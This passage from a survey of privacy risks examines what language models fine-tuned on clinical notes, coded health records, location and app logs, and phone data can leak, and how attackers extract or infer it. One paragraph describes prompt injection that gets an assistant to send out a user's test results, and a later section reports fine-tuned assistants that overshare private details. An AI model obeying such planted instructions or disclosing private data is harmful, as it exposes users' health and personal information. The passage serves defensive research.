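Exact matching misses long texts reproduced with small errors and medical histories leaked in different words. Suppose a record reads "he relapsed in March and stopped taking methadone", and a model writes "came off methadone in the spring after a relapse". The two share no long run of words, but the output still reveals the relapse, the end of methadone treatment and roughly when they happened.

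Long exact matches are often harmless. Li and colleagues examined 400 passages of 50 tokens that a model had reproduced from its collection of clinical guidelines, and 192 were the same disclaimer.

Looser measures of memorisation, which compare overlapping words or meaning, found up to twice as many possible cases in the published medical texts. But they also count more correct guesses as memorisation, and even a person who finds a matching statement in a patient's record cannot tell whether the model learned it there.

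### Linking a name to a diagnosis

A leaked name does the most harm when it is linked to a medical condition. In an early study, *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model would reveal such a link. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, on hospital notes from the MIMIC research collection. Their version of the notes had no real names, so they inserted invented ones. They then asked the model to complete sentences of the form "Mr John Doe is a patient with ...".

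BERT had learned which conditions were common in the hospital, but not which patients had them. When the attack used a patient's name, the model's answers scored between 0.61 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Ignoring the name and ranking conditions by how common they were scored 0.93. Adding the patient's name to every sentence of the training notes made almost no difference. A second program, trained to read conditions from BERT's internal state, did slightly better without the name.

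These results are now mainly of historical interest. BERT is poor at writing text, and only 0.3 percent of the sentences in the original notes mentioned a patient's last name. Lehman and colleagues warned that larger models that write from left to right might memorise more, and the Yale results suggest they were right. But neither the Munich nor the Yale study repeated Lehman and colleagues' central test, so it is unclear how often a current model would connect the right condition to the right name.

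### Records made of codes

Hospitals also store records as sequences of codes for diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and the time between them. Some models are trained on these sequences instead of sentences and predict the next event in a patient's history. Codes make these predictions easier to score because each diagnosis has a fixed form, but a correct prediction can still come from medical knowledge rather than from memorising the patient's record.

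In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested EHRMamba2, a model trained on a later version of MIMIC. They gave it the beginning of a patient's record without any codes for a sensitive condition, had it generate many continuations, and flagged the patient if the condition appeared in more than 30 percent of them.

The model flagged nobody when given only basic details such as age. Given the first 50 codes, it flagged 202 patients for a mental health condition (72 percent correctly), 162 for substance abuse (58 percent) and 23 for an infectious disease (41 percent). But it missed most patients with these conditions, finding from 2 percent of those with an infectious disease to 11 percent of those with a mental health condition.

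Many of these predictions may come from medical reasoning. One record contained a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. The researchers were more concerned about the case of a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 percent of continuations. They thought the patient's age and falls were too little information to support that prediction, though falls and heavy drinking often go together.

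To test whether the model had memorised a patient or learned a general pattern, researchers changed the patient's age and ran the prompt again. If the prediction disappeared after a small change, they took it as a sign of memorisation. In the two cases they show, the prediction held at similar ages, which points to a general pattern.

The closest matches to real records were also among the least revealing. They were short sequences of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal results.

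In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the coded records of 228,508 patients and tested it on both these patients and others left out of training, a control that most of the earlier medical studies lack. The model predicted later events better for patients in the training data, but by at most 0.7 percentage points.

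They then tested whether the model would reveal a diagnosis of depression, using 300 patients with the diagnosis from the training data and 300 from outside it. The model received just enough of each record to distinguish it from all the training records. At its best stage of training, it predicted depression in 16.4 percent of continuations for patients in the training data and 16.8 percent for those outside it. For patients without the diagnosis, it predicted depression in 11 to 12 percent of continuations. The model could distinguish slightly between patients with and without depression, but it did no better for patients whose records it had trained on.

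This doesn't rule out memorisation, because the prompts were deliberately short. For about a third of patients, the diagnosis first appears after the 1,000th token in the record, where the test could easily miss it.

For a more sensitive test, Stibbe and colleagues trained a second model on the same records with the letter A or B added at random to the end of each. As with other planted strings, the model can predict the letter better than chance only by memorising the patient's record. The model noticeably favoured the right letter for 30,529 patients and the wrong one for 22,311. For patients left out of training, the two counts were almost equal. The model had therefore memorised something about many patients, but very weakly. It strongly favoured the right letter for only one patient and the wrong letter for one other.

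A model trained instead on only 1,000 patients until it overfitted recovered nearly every letter. This test was deliberately extreme, but an assistant trained repeatedly on one owner's health notes may resemble that model more than it resembles one trained on 228,508 patients. The main model also had only about 50 million parameters, so a large language model might retain more from the same records.

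### When membership reveals a diagnosis

An attacker can sometimes learn a patient's diagnosis just by confirming that their medical record was used to train a model, without extracting anything from the record. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* gives the example of a model that predicts whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. If an attacker can prove that a person's blood tests were used to train it, they know that the person has cancer.

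How much an attacker learns from discovering that someone was in the training data depends on who else was in it. About 12 percent of the patients in Stibbe and colleagues' records had a depression diagnosis. Learning that someone's records were included would suggest a 12 percent chance of depression, which may be little different from what an attacker would already have assumed. If the data came from a depression clinic, the same discovery would make a depression diagnosis almost certain. Membership would be similarly revealing if an app for people with diabetes or fertility problems trained a model on its users' data.

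*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could tell which examples were used to train Llemr, a model fine-tuned to answer questions about patients in MIMIC. The attack compared the model's loss on 10,000 questions and answers from the training data with its loss on 10,000 others. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the attack detected only 1.46 percent of the training examples.

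A positive result changes the odds that a record was in the data by the ratio of these two rates:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

The ratio here is 1.46, so an attacker who starts out 10 percent sure that a record was used would be only 14 percent sure after a positive result.

The attack worked just as well with rephrased questions and answers, detecting 1.59 percent, so an attacker would not need the exact training text. The main attack was simple and did not subtract the base model's loss, so a better method might detect more. It also tested each question separately, although a patient can have many questions in the data. Combining them could give a stronger signal, just as user inference combines a person's emails.

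Tonekaboni and colleagues also found only a weak signal of which patients were in the training data. Even with 1,024 tokens of a patient's record, EHRMamba2's predictions showed no statistically significant difference between training patients and others.

### Rare conditions

A rare condition can identify a patient even if the record contains no name. If a hospital serves 500,000 people and a disease affects one person in 100,000, about five of them have it, and age and sex may be enough to single out one. Anyone who knows that patient can then recognize the record as theirs and learn what else it contains.

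Removing names, addresses and dates does not make a medical record anonymous, because the diagnosis itself can identify the patient. Removing the diagnosis as well would often make the record useless for training. A combination of common events can also be unique to one patient. Stibbe and colleagues could choose the prompts for their depression test because the beginning of a patient's record, without any name, was enough to distinguish it from more than 228,000 others.

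Tonekaboni and colleagues looked for leaks about patients with a diagnosis or procedure that occurred only once in the training data. They gave the model the patient's age and the rare code, then checked whether it predicted a sensitive condition. They found two cases concerning, in which the rare codes were for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode. Either code almost reveals the sensitive condition by itself, so the predictions are weak evidence that the model memorized any patient's data.

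They also singled out patients over 85, who make up about 5 percent of the records. A model is more likely to memorise individual patients in this group because it trains on fewer examples of them, and an outsider trying to identify a leaked record has fewer people to consider. Average results can hide this risk, since a model could leak nothing about 99 percent of patients and still expose the few whom their neighbours would recognise.

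## Behavioural logs

A behavioural log lists events in time order, such as opening an app, buying something or arriving at a place. The coded hospital records that some medical models train on have the same basic form. To train a language model on a log, a developer has to decide how to write each event as tokens, and that decision limits what the model can later leak.

### How a log becomes training data

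*MISApp* (2026) describes a system for predicting the next app a person will open. Each entry in its raw log records only the app, the time and the mobile base station.

The simplest way to turn behavioural logs into training data is to write the events out as text. In *Tuning Language Models for Robust Prediction of Diverse User Behaviors*, Meng, Ding and colleagues (2025) converted phone logs into entries like "(1, 16, home, Exercise)", which seem to give the day, hour, place and activity. In each training example, the prompt contains a person's recent entries and a list of possible activities, and the answer is the next activity. They then trained a LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these examples.

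This format discards a lot of sensitive detail. It records a place as "home" rather than as an address. In a second dataset, the researchers grouped apps into 24 types, which would remove the name of a fertility clinic's app. Training also scores only the activity, so it does little to teach the model where or when the activity happened.

Rare activities still stand out. Of the 37 activities in the main dataset, 16 make up over 97 percent of the events. The most common accounts for 43.6 percent and the rarest for 0.0163 percent. A model that predicted events from these frequencies alone would have a loss of 1.2 bits on the most common activity and 12.6 bits on the rarest, so a rare event can shift the weights much as a random PIN does in text.

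Other systems keep more detail by giving each product or place its own code. *Secrets Everywhere* (Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck, 2026) used records from Japan that show which 500-metre square of a city a phone was in every half hour. A full day becomes 48 tokens, and the token for someone's home square is nearly as revealing as the address. Sensor readings can appear as numbers in ordinary text, such as "9 pm, 4,200 steps, heart rate 71". For an assistant that operates apps, the log pairs each screenshot with the tap or typing that followed, and the model learns to predict the action.

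*BehaveGPT* (2025) describes a model trained on over two million log entries from 81,102 users of Honor phones. That is about 25 entries per person, far fewer than a phone would collect to train a model of its owner.

### Why a log identifies people without their names

Suppose an attacker has the location logs of a million phones, with no names attached, and knows that Leila was near the hospital at nine on Monday. If one phone in 200 was there at that time, about 5,000 phones match. A second known place and time, equally common, cuts the number to 25. A third leaves an average of 0.125 phones besides Leila's, so hers is probably the only match. In general, the expected number of other matches is

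$$N p^m$$

where $N$ is the number of phones, $p$ is the share that matches each point and $m$ is the number of points the attacker knows.

The formula assumes the points are independent, but neighbours who work together share many places and times, so telling them apart may take more points.

Real data give similar results. De Montjoye and colleagues showed in 2013 that four randomly chosen points, each a place and a time, single out almost everyone in a set of mobile phone records (95 percent, according to *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*). *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) reports that in the Japanese data, covering 100,000 people, one point singles out about 13 percent, two points 97 percent and three nearly everyone.

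Adding more people to a location dataset does little to prevent re-identification. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* extrapolates from data on up to a million people and estimates that, in a population of 20 million, four location points would single out at least 73 percent of people and five points at least 90 percent. In the formula, doubling the number of phones only doubles the number of matches, while adding one more point divides it by 200.

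The apps a person uses can also identify them. Sekara, Alessandretti and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage*, studied which apps 3.5 million people in 33 countries used over a year, but not when or for how long. Four apps chosen at random from a person's phone were enough to single out 21.8 percent of people, while the four least popular were enough for 91.2 percent. The second figure is close to a worst case, since an attacker would rarely know exactly those four. Over the whole year, 99.7 percent of people used a combination of apps that nobody else in the study used.

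These studies measure the logs and involve no language model. They matter for training because, if a model reproduces part of Leila's log without her name, someone who knows a few of her movements can recognise it as hers. That person could also prompt the model with those movements to extract the rest of the log.

### Why exact copies are the wrong test

There is much less evidence on leakage from training for logs than for text. Researchers have extracted identifiers from models fine-tuned on real emails and hospital records, and Google has planted phrases in a keyboard model trained on real phones. The most detailed tests on logs use small location models, not language models. None of the studies described here extracts a person's log from a language model fine-tuned on logs.

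The usual extraction test, which looks for exact matches, also works poorly on logs. If Leila is at home from seven in the evening until eight in the morning, her half-hourly log repeats the same square 26 times. A model that reproduces those 26 tokens has revealed only one fact, where she lives. If the model instead places her weekly clinic visit half an hour too late, the test counts a failure, although the output still reveals the visit.

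Planted strings have a different weakness when used in location logs. They work for text because a random PIN is not part of the pattern the model is supposed to learn. In a location log, as Kouam and colleagues point out, that pattern is also the private information. A person's commute is the best predictor of where they will be tomorrow, and they may want to hide it. A randomly invented route looks so unlike real travel that researchers may learn little about real people from a model's response to it.

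The researchers checked this by planting an invented route in the training data of several location models. Its exposure score did not consistently match the scores of real routes. It was well above them in some models and near the bottom of their range in one.

### Location models

Kouam and colleagues therefore compare each person's real route with plausible alternatives. They trained models on 2,000 three-day routes at a time. For each one, they collected at least 100 routes that the model had not trained on, from people who moved in a similar way in other places. If someone stays home until eight, travels five kilometres east and returns at six, the alternatives follow roughly the same pattern elsewhere in the city. The researchers then rank the routes by the probability the model gives them and compute

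$$\text{preference} = \frac{\text{rank of the real route}}{\text{number of alternatives}}$$

A route that ranks fourth against 200 alternatives scores 0.02. If the model had memorised nothing, about one route in ten should score below 0.1. The table shows results for a small recurrent network, an older type of sequence model.

| Data | Next location predicted correctly | Training routes scoring below 0.1 |
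|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, phone network records | 89.7% | 67% |
| Shanghai, phone network records | 73.2% | 21.8% |
| Japanese city, app locations | 18.2% | 88.9% |

The Japanese result shows that a model can be poor at prediction and still strongly favour the routes it trained on. However, the test probably overstates memorisation. The researchers chose the most typical route in each group for training, and those routes might have been easier to predict anyway. The alternatives may also cross squares that hardly appear in the training data, since 2,000 routes cannot cover all of a city's 30,785 squares well. Training a second model without a particular route would show how much of the preference for that route comes from training on it.

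In the Shenzhen data, people with regular routines were the most exposed. The smallest network tested, which represents each place with ten numbers, had the highest average exposure of all the models, so shrinking a model to fit on a phone may not protect its users.

Routes with higher memorisation scores were generally easier to extract. The researchers gave the model the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a three-day route and counted the attempts needed to recover the rest. The relationship was clear in the Shanghai data but weaker elsewhere.

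An attacker may not need any part of a user's route to find the place they visit most. In *Where Have You Been?*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked models that recommend places to visit, trained on New York check-ins from the apps Foursquare and Gowalla. These models take a user's ID as an input, so the attacker enters the ID with each of 50 random places in turn and averages the predictions. In one test on Foursquare data, this revealed the most visited place of about 30 percent of users, compared with 0.04 percent for a random guess. Always guessing the city's most popular place would be a tougher comparison.

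This attack extracted information the model needs for its predictions, so it worked best when the model predicted new data most accurately and became less effective with further training. The other three attacks, which tried to recover whole routes or detect whether a place or route was in the training data, kept improving as the model overfitted.

Both routine and unusual data can be exposed. Cai and colleagues found it easier to confirm that a user had visited a place if few other people went there, so a visit to a specialist clinic would be easier to confirm than one to a railway station.

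Updates from federated training can leak locations too. *Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports that attacks designed for text and images had little success on location data. Because people move gradually, its own attack uses the place recovered in one round as the starting guess for the next. *Extracting Spatiotemporal Data from Gradients with Large Language Models* (2024) adds a language model to the attack to suggest likely places, and reports successful reconstruction. The model being attacked is an ordinary location model, not a language model.

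*Federated Privacy-preserving Collaborative Filtering for On-Device Next App Prediction* (2023) proposes a system in which phones jointly train a model to predict the next app a user will open, and anonymise what they send. The system is designed to protect users and its model is simpler than a language model, so the paper provides little evidence of what a language model trained on app openings would leak.

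### Recommenders built on language models

The most direct evidence about language models fine-tuned on behavioural logs comes from recommender systems. In *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote people's histories as questions. A film record contains the titles a person liked and disliked, a question about whether they will like another film, and the answer, "Yes." or "No." The researchers trained LoRA adapters on 80 percent of the records and tested whether an attacker could tell those records from the rest.

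Simply checking the model's loss did not work. On a T5 model, this method scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on the four datasets, where 0.5 is chance. Many records differ by only one title, and a yes-or-no answer gives the model little to memorise.

The researchers' own attack assumes that the attacker already has 5 percent of the training records. The attacker uses these and some records from outside the training data to train a second model, which imitates the target but exaggerates the difference in how it treats the two kinds of record. A simple classifier then uses the second model's behaviour to classify a record as training data or not. The table gives the scores when both models came from the same family.

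| Data | T5 | GPT-2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Book-Crossing (books) | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Delicious (bookmarks) | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Last.FM (music) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.66 |

There are reasons to be cautious about the highest scores. The Last.FM percentages are consistent with a test on just 44 records, which would make them very noisy. On MovieLens, one of the standard tests scored 0.09 against Llama 3. A score that far below 0.5 is as informative as one far above it, because the attacker could reverse every answer. But memorisation should push the score above 0.5, because it should make training records easier for the model to predict. The training records may have differed from the other records before training, in which case the new attack could be detecting that difference. Running the attack on the base models would help to check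 this.

Public logs create the same problem as the Enron emails, since a base model may have already memorised them. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) cites a memorisation rate of about 81 percent for GPT-4 on one version of MovieLens and 13 percent for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

In *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation*, Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied what a recommendation model retains from many customers' histories. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the order in which Amazon customers reviewed products. For each customer, they listed up to 50 products that most often came directly after the customer's own products in the training data. More of the Qwen model's top five recommendations came from this list than those of a recommender without a pretrained language model. The same model trained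 from random weights recommended products from the list much less often, which suggests that pretraining contributes to this effect.

Most such pairs are harmless, since many people buy football socks after football boots. But if only one customer bought a certain medical device after a certain book, recommending the device to the book's next buyer reproduces part of that customer's purchase history. The study examines recommendation quality, so it is unclear how often this happens.

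Some recommenders place a person's history in the prompt instead of training on it. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents attacks that detect whether someone's history is in the prompt. Their success does not depend on what the model's weights contain.

### Agents trained on screen recordings

A phone agent is a model that operates apps for the user by reading the screen and tapping or typing. *MobileA3gent* (2025) describes a way to train one on people's everyday phone use. A model on each phone infers from the recorded screens what the user was trying to do, so people don't have to be paid to label the recordings. The phones then train the agent together through federated learning.

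These recordings could contain almost anything on a phone, including other people's messages. *FedGUI* (2026), a benchmark for training agents this way, warns that model updates could expose identities, payments and health records, but leaves protection to future work. Neither source measures how much data leaks.

The nearest measurements come from related models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests OpenVLA, which controls a robot based on what its camera sees. The attacker compares the model's actions with those in a recorded demonstration to infer whether the model was trained on it. Before fine-tuning, the attack scored 0.50, the level of chance. The score rose to 0.80 after 1,000 training steps, 0.91 after 3,000 and about 0.92 later. The robot's success rate was 60 percent at 1,000 steps and about 70 percent later, so stopping early enough to prevent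 the leak would leave a much less useful robot.

This result is more convincing because it includes the score before fine-tuning, a control that the recommender study needed. But robots often train many times on a small set of demonstrations. A phone agent trained repeatedly on one owner's habits might resemble these robots, while one trained on brief recordings from many people might leak less.

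Models can also retain image details that are irrelevant to the task. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025), researchers added a "favorite number" to training images of real or invented people but never asked the model about it. After 100 passes through the data, an attack could tell a person's own number from someone else's with a score of about 0.7. A bank balance in the corner of a screenshot might be retained in a similar way, though 100 passes is a lot of repetition.

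### What an app can infer without any training

Priva-See is an experimental app that shows people what a language model can infer from the data on their phones. Its models only read that data in a prompt, so the results measure what someone can infer from data an app is allowed to read, not what leaks from training.

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 465 adults in the United States installed an app that read their contacts, calendar, current location and ten photos, along with reminders on iPhones. The app chose photos likely to be revealing, for example by favouring screenshots and folders with names like "private". Two Llama models with 70 and 90 billion parameters analysed the data on a university's servers, and each participant then saw five conclusions about themselves.

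Participants rated 48.8 percent of the conclusions accurate, 16.7 percent somewhat accurate, and 30.9 percent somewhat or extremely inaccurate. The conclusions were most often about location (24.7 percent), finances (17.4 percent) and relationships (11.3 percent). Another 8.5 percent concerned medical conditions and 2.6 percent mental health. One conclusion correctly named a participant's attention disorder and the drug they took for it.

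The accuracy figure combines very different kinds of correct conclusions. Some were vague enough to fit many people, such as being a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income. Others needed no inference, as when the model copied an insurance policy number from the data. The researchers compare their results with a study in which data brokers were right about people's age and gender 24.4 percent of the time. But choosing five conclusions that seem likely to be right is easier than filling in the same two facts about everyone.

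The app did not read any history of movements or app use, so a full behavioural log might reveal more. The models were far larger than those on phones, and the study does not test whether a phone-sized model would do as well.

About a quarter of the conclusions concerned "you or someone close to you". In one case, a calendar entry with a name and the word "ultrasound" suggested a pregnancy. A friend whose appointment is in someone else's calendar cannot choose which apps can read it.

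The experience made participants less comfortable giving apps access to each of the four kinds of data the researchers asked about. Comfort fell most for photos and least for contacts, where it was already low, though thirteen people became more comfortable with sharing. Fifty-two percent of participants said they would handle permissions differently in future, and 28 percent said they would not.

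Participants were comfortable with 66 percent of the accurate conclusions but only 27 percent of the extremely inaccurate ones. Those who disliked an accurate conclusion mostly objected that the subject was private.

Radway and colleagues recommend that permission requests explain what an app could infer from the data as well as what it could read. People who agree to share their calendar may not realise that they are also sharing their religion or a diagnosis. The study recorded only what participants intended to do, so it is unknown whether they later refused more requests.

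## What stays at risk when training never leaves the device

Even if a phone trains a model on its owner's data and sends nothing elsewhere, the trained adapter stays on the phone, and any app the phone permits can query the personalised model.

### How much an ordinary phone can train

Geng and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for models with up to a billion parameters on an iQOO 15, an Android phone with 16 gigabytes of memory. The table gives the peak memory and training time for two sets of multiple-choice questions.

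| Model | Parameters | Peak memory | School science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 1.2 GB | 5 hours | 36 hours |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 4.0 GB | 12 hours | 49 hours |
| Qwen2.5 | 500 million | 2.9 GB | 8 hours | 26 hours |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 8.9 GB | 36 hours | 143 hours |

On-device training gave results close to those of the same training on a server. The largest model answered 41.4 percent of the science questions correctly, compared with 42.8 percent for the server version. Training it on those questions used about 103 kilojoules, roughly one and a half charges of a 5,000 mAh battery.

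Older phones can do this too, but slowly. On two Huawei phones with 8 gigabytes of memory, several models ran out of memory until the researchers switched on memory-saving methods, such as keeping most of the model on disk and loading one part at a time. Both phones then completed training on all four models, the largest of which had half a billion parameters. On one phone, a single training step on eight short texts took about five minutes, and about ten once the battery fell below 60 percent and the software slowed the training down. Speed depends on more than model size, since the iPhone 17 Pro in the study by Geyko and colleagues trained an adapter for a much larger model in under two hours.

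Geng and colleagues also tested a health assistant with 28 students, who wore smartwatches for three months. On each student's phone, the app filled in templates with the student's steps, calories, walking distance, heart rate and sleep to produce 8,000 questions and answers, then trained an adapter on them at night. GPT-5.5, used as the judge, rated the personalised models' answers above the base model's for all five kinds of question.

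The study measures answer quality, not leakage, but its design makes memorisation more likely. Five daily measurements over three months make about 450 figures. If each question used one figure, a single pass through the 8,000 questions would repeat each figure about 18 times. In the test by Schwarzschild and colleagues, codes that the model could not copy from the question reached the maximum exposure by 16 appearances. Many of the students' questions were about averages and trends, so individual figures may have appeared fewer than 18 times.

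The raw records stayed on the phones, but the researchers published all 224,000 questions and answers the app made from them, with random numbers in place of the students' identities. The students had agreed to take part in a study. A commercial app would have no need to publish anything, but it could still train on the phone and upload the answers.

### The adapter as a file

The health app saves its adapter in a standard format that common software on any computer can open. Such files are small. For a model with 24 layers, each with four matrices of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, rank-8 adapters for all the matrices have about 3.1 million weights in total. At two bytes per weight, they take up about 6 megabytes, the size of a photo or two.

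How much an intruder gains from the adapter file depends on what else they can reach. Someone holding Leila's unlocked phone can read her messages directly, so the adapter adds little. It reveals more if the messages have been deleted or if it is copied somewhere without them. When Leila deletes her message about Tomasz, an adapter already trained on it does not change. A backup may also copy the adapter to a cloud account or an old laptop, depending on the phone's settings and whether the app's developer excluded the file.

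People also share adapters deliberately. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the end of 2023, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 12,000 LoRA models, some with over 100,000 downloads a month. Someone who uploads an adapter that imitates their writing style may not realise that it also contains traces of the emails it was trained on.

Ran and colleagues tested how well an attacker with both the adapter and the base model could recognise training records. The attacker knew nothing about the training data, and the researchers chose training settings to avoid overfitting. With adapters for Llama 2, the attacks scored 0.765 on news articles, 0.721 on chatbot conversations and 0.775 on medical exam questions, where guessing would score 0.5. Comparing the adapted model with its base consistently made the attacks stronger. An earlier study that found LoRA safe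 from membership inference had tried only one attack. An adapter trained every night on one person's records would probably be more exposed.

Membership inference needs a specific record to test, but other methods use the model's weights to infer the general character of the training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a method that uses gradients to select, from a pool of candidate texts, those that best explain the change from the base model to the fine-tuned one. A new model trained on the selected texts did well at the same task even when none of them came from the real training data, so the method recovers the kind of text used but not necessarily the text itself. *WARP* (2026) estimates what share of the training data came from each of several subject areas, provided the attacker can sample from the same source. Applied to a personal adapter,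 either method might reveal that the owner had been writing a lot about illness.

*Diff Mining* (2026) works with the scores that a model gives each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, it takes the difference

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{FT}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{B}}(x)$$

where $\ell_{\text{FT}}$ is the fine-tuned model's score and $\ell_{\text{B}}$ is the base model's. It combines the differences over many texts and ranks the tokens by their importance to the fine-tuned model. If pieces of "chemotherapy" came near the top of the list for Leila's adapter, an attacker would have a strong hint without knowing any of her messages. The researchers designed the method to find out what fine-tuning taught a model, and its value against personal adapters is untested in the studies described here.

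### Which apps can question the model

An adapter that belongs to one app normally serves only that app. An adapter for a phone-wide assistant is more exposed because other software may be able to send it requests. aospbooks' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, an independent guide to Android, describes two ways for assistants and apps to work together. AppFunctions lets an assistant call functions that an app makes available, while Computer Control gives an AI agent a virtual display on which it can tap, swipe and take screenshots. Such an agent could in principle open a health app, type a question and read the answer, even if the app gives other software no direct access to its model.

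An app that receives only the model's answers cannot compute losses, so most of the membership tests above would not work. But it can try to extract training data as often as the phone allows.

An outsider may be able to extract private data without an app, through an attack called prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the assistant will read, such as an instruction to include the owner's latest test results in its reply. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* describes new safeguards against this attack for when its Gemini assistant acts on a user's behalf.

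### What Android's enclave isolates

The remaining danger is an attacker who takes over the operating system, which normally keeps apps out of each other's files. In October 2026, Google announced a protection against this called Android on-device AI seal, or AISeal. It uses a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system that can split the phone's memory into separate virtual machines. AISeal puts personal data and the software that processes it into one of these machines. Ang and Jiang explain that the data should remain unreadable even if an attacker fully controls Android outside that machine.

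The hypervisor, pKVM, has passed a security certification that, according to SecurityWeek, tests whether a system can resist skilled, well-funded attackers, including ones with inside knowledge. Google says phone makers will have to use isolation technology of the same standard for various security operations.

Several things stay outside this protection:

- *The original text.* A messaging app has to show messages on the screen, so an attacker who controls the operating system can read them there, whatever happens to the copy in the vault.
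- *Other apps' adapters.* An adapter that a health app trains and stores by itself is in the app's own files, not in the vault.
- *The answers.* Ang and Jiang give the example of an assistant that summarises the user's schedule inside the vault. The finished summary then passes to the ordinary part of the phone, where the app that asked for it can keep it or send it on.

The model's answers are the hardest of these to protect, because the system exists to produce them. The vault's controls can block access to the raw database, but if a permitted app sends a harmless query and the model includes a diagnosis in its answer, the app receives the diagnosis too. Privacy then depends on how reliably the model withholds sensitive information, which fine-tuning can weaken.

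### How harmless training can weaken discretion

Information can be appropriate to share in one setting and harmful in another. Leila's assistant may remind her about a clinic appointment, but it should not mention the clinic when it tells her manager she will be late. Researchers call a model's ability to make this distinction contextual privacy. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning can destroy this ability, even if the training data contains no example of a privacy violation.

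The researchers wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, for tasks such as scheduling or finding documents, and two good answers to each. In one version, the assistant asked before looking in emails or files the user had not mentioned, while in the other it used whatever it had access to. Both versions solved the tasks equally well. They fine-tuned copies of the same models on each version and tested them on unrelated situations.

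The main test, PrivacyLens, has 493 scenarios in which a model knows private details and must choose between sharing and withholding them. Goel and colleagues report the relative change in accuracy:

$$\Delta_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

The models trained to use everything lost 70.2 percent of their accuracy on average, and GPT-4o mini lost 98.1 percent. Models trained on the cautious answers lost less than 1.5 percent. On a second test, which checks whether a model wrongly brings up information from earlier conversations, the average loss was 15 percent.

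The size of the main effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers say accuracy fell from about 90 percent to between 6 and 12 percent, but a relative loss of 70.2 percent would leave about 27 percent, and one of 98.1 percent would leave under 2 percent.

Real data had a smaller effect. After training on 3,000 conversations about emotional situations, GPT-4o mini lost 24.3 percent of its accuracy and GPT-4.1 mini lost 20.4 percent. Customer support conversations caused losses of 17 to 19 percent, while school mathematics problems caused almost none. Adding irrelevant facts about the user, such as age and occupation, to the emotional conversations raised GPT-4o mini's loss to 33.3 percent. Even code that printed its internal variables caused losses of about 20 percent, perhaps because the models learned to display any information available to them.

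Ordinary safety checks would miss the problem, because the models trained on emotional and support conversations did about as well as before on common-sense tests, and their scores for refusing harmful tasks changed by at most 2 percent.

Messages on a phone are more like the emotional conversations than like school mathematics. The most damaging training examples were first-person accounts of feelings and experiences, developed over several turns with a sympathetic assistant. Removing the worst tenth of the examples reduced GPT-4o mini's loss on the emotional data from 24.3 to 14.9 percent.

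The study did not include phone-sized models. The only open model had 8 billion parameters, and the others were OpenAI's. A smaller model may also start with poorer judgement, so training may degrade it less. The researchers found no significant loss of judgement when they put up to 256 examples of the eager assistant into the prompt instead of training on them. Personalising a phone's model by retrieving a few old emails should therefore avoid this harm, though the model can still repeat what those emails contain.

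A model that is worse at judging what to keep private may also reveal text it was never trained on, such as a newly received message.

### Memories that later training brings back

A personal adapter may keep training for months. Training on new text gradually changes the weights that stored the old text, so the model may stop producing a phone number it had memorized. Two studies tested whether further training can make a model produce such information again.

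In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 models on personal data and then on other tasks, until direct questions recovered almost none of that data. They then fine-tuned the models on 30 real pairs from the original data, such as names with email addresses, and asked about everyone else in it. The table shows the results for the largest model (about 1.6 billion parameters).

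| Information requested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses from Enron | 0.11% | 35.19% |
| Those outside enron.com | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| Places linked to people in court cases | 0.22% | 6.16% |
| Social security numbers in a public privacy dataset | 0.06% | 2.08% |

The first row mostly shows guessing, since 30 examples are plenty to teach a model the usual format of Enron's addresses. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on Yahoo addresses, nearly 90 percent of its answers were Yahoo addresses. Guessing may also explain their best-known result, in which GPT-3.5 gave 69.9 percent of the Enron addresses correctly after fine-tuning on ten examples.

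The social security numbers are better evidence, because a nine-digit number can't be inferred from a name. The 2.08 percent rate is about 34 of 1,618 numbers, compared with one before fine-tuning.

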